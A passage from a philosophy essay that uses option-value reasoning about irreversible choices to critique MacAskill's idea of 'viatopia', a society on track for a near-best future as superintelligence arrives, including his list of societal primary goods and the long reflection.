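The periods might also be generations, in which case the people who get 3 are dead by the time anyone gets 10, and the later gain doesn't compensate them. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen's Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) includes the sacrifice of one generation for later ones among the questions a theory of reform must answer, and argues that such a theory requires an account of perfect justice. I doubt that this question requires one, because answering it takes a view about how to weigh one generation's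 losses against another's gains, and a description of the perfect society could leave that open.

### Steps that are hard to reverse

Some steps deserve more caution because nobody can undo them. Suppose the town is considering a road across its old meadow. The road would be worth 10 if traffic grows and −6 if it doesn't, and each is equally likely. Building now has an expected value of 2. If the town waits a year, it will find out whether traffic is growing and can leave the road unbuilt if it isn't. Even if the delay reduces the road's value from 10 to 9, waiting has an expected value of 4.5, because the town has a 50 percent chance of a road worth 9 and otherwise keeps its meadow.

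The difference of 2.5 is the value of keeping the option open. In 1974, Kenneth Arrow and the economist Anthony Fisher showed that such a value can exist even for someone who doesn't mind taking risks. This value depends on the town learning something useful while it waits. If it will know no more next year than it knows now, waiting only delays the road. The town should also build now if a long delay would leave the road worth less than 4 by the time the town knew about the traffic.

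Doing nothing can close options too. A cap on agents will be harder to impose after years of free bidding, and a patient who needs treatment this month loses that option if the clinic postpones its decision until next year. So wanting to keep options open isn't always a reason to leave things as they are.

### Viatopia

Some philosophers want to apply this idea to the whole of society. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), MacAskill defines viatopia as an intermediate stage at which society is "on track for a near-best future", even if nobody yet knows what that future is. The name means "by way of this place". He compares viatopia to a good education, which helps a teenager who has little idea what she wants to do with her life.

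MacAskill's essay is about the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain. He thinks this development will force people to make decisions that could set the course of the future indefinitely, and that hardly anyone has described what people should aim for.

MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians choose an ideal end state and aim for it, but many past utopias look dreadful to us, and ours would probably look dreadful to our descendants. The other approach is to fix the most urgent problems one at a time, which Karl Popper called piecemeal engineering and the futurist Kevin Kelly calls protopianism. MacAskill sees a lot to like in it, but he thinks it gives no guidance on how to prioritise when many huge problems arrive at once, such as whether to speed up AI to cure diseases sooner or slow it down to gain wisdom and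 security.

This criticism succeeds against people who consider only near-term results. It is weaker against Sen's comparative approach, which can compare whole paths, including their distant effects and the options they keep open.

To describe viatopia, MacAskill adapts Rawls's idea of primary goods, which are things that rational people want whatever else they want. He suggests that societies have primary goods too. These could include:

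- material abundance
- advanced science and technology
- enough coordination to prevent wars and other destructive competition
- the ability to gain from trade
- a very low risk of catastrophe

He also wants conditions that help a society steer itself, such as keeping many different futures possible, encouraging people to reflect on their values, and having debates that better arguments tend to win. These arrangements should be hard for anyone to overturn. Both lists are provisional.

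Viatopia could, for example, take the form of the "long reflection", which MacAskill and Toby Ord proposed earlier. People would first make the world stable and safe from calamity, then debate what the most flourishing society would be like.

### Testing viatopia

Viatopia doesn't require anyone to know the best future, but its definition seems to assume a ranking of futures. If no future were better than any other, "near-best" would mean nothing. The ranking also needs to measure how much better one future is than another. Suppose one society has a 60 percent chance of a future worth 100 and a 40 percent chance of one worth 0, while another is certain of a future worth 70. Only the first can reach a near-best future, but the second has the higher expected value, and many people would rather live in it.

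MacAskill could reasonably reply that a ranking may exist even if nobody knows it yet, but someone still has to judge whether a society is on track. We know that education helps teenagers because we have watched millions of them grow up, but nobody has watched a civilisation go on to a near-best future. If people's values don't converge, the ranking may also differ from person to person, so a society could be on track for one person's near-best future but not another's. A more modest aim would be a society from which people with many different values could reach futures they consider good.

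The goods on the list aren't entirely neutral either. Material abundance is useful for most aims, but it may make it harder for a religious community that values simplicity to keep up its way of life. Someone who wants wild places left alone might prefer that people had less power to change them. Sen raised a related objection to Rawls's primary goods: people differ in how well they can turn them into good lives. A disabled person can do less than an able-bodied person with the same income. Societies probably differ in this way too, so a good that every society can use may still favour some societies' aims over others'.

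The steering conditions are more controversial. A traditional community might see encouragement to reflect on its values as an attempt to get rid of them. MacAskill can defend reflection as a way to find and correct mistakes, but that defense relies on a view about how people should form their values, as fair-process theories do.

The list also has a second-best problem. Technological capability may be good for a society that can avoid war, but it could be disastrous for one that can't, because that society might use it to build more destructive weapons. A society that gained four of the five goods might therefore be in more danger than one that had none of them. To use the list as a guide, people need to know which goods to pursue first, and the list doesn't give an order.

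Keeping options open can conflict with worthwhile commitments. A society that permanently abolishes slavery closes an option that few people would want to keep open. Some options exist only because people have closed others. A doctor may not move to a town unless it promises her a job for ten years, so a town that refused to make any commitments would have fewer choices. MacAskill's list includes stable structures as well as a wide range of possible futures, and those structures work by making some futures hard to reach.

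So it can't be right to keep as many options open as possible. It seems better to ask what an option is worth, how hard it would be to get back, and whether using it would take options away from other people. By this standard, the town can permanently forbid its mayors to cancel elections, because a mayor who canceled them could close almost every other option. The town has less reason to adopt the assembly permanently, so it could commit to the assembly for ten years and then review the decision. That would be long enough for people to make plans, though not everyone could wait for the review.

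The long reflection raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. Some people would be born during it and die before it reached any conclusions. If they lived well, they might lose little. But if the reflection delayed cures or left people poor, their losses would count against it, just as the early periods at 3 and 5 count against the course that ends at 10.
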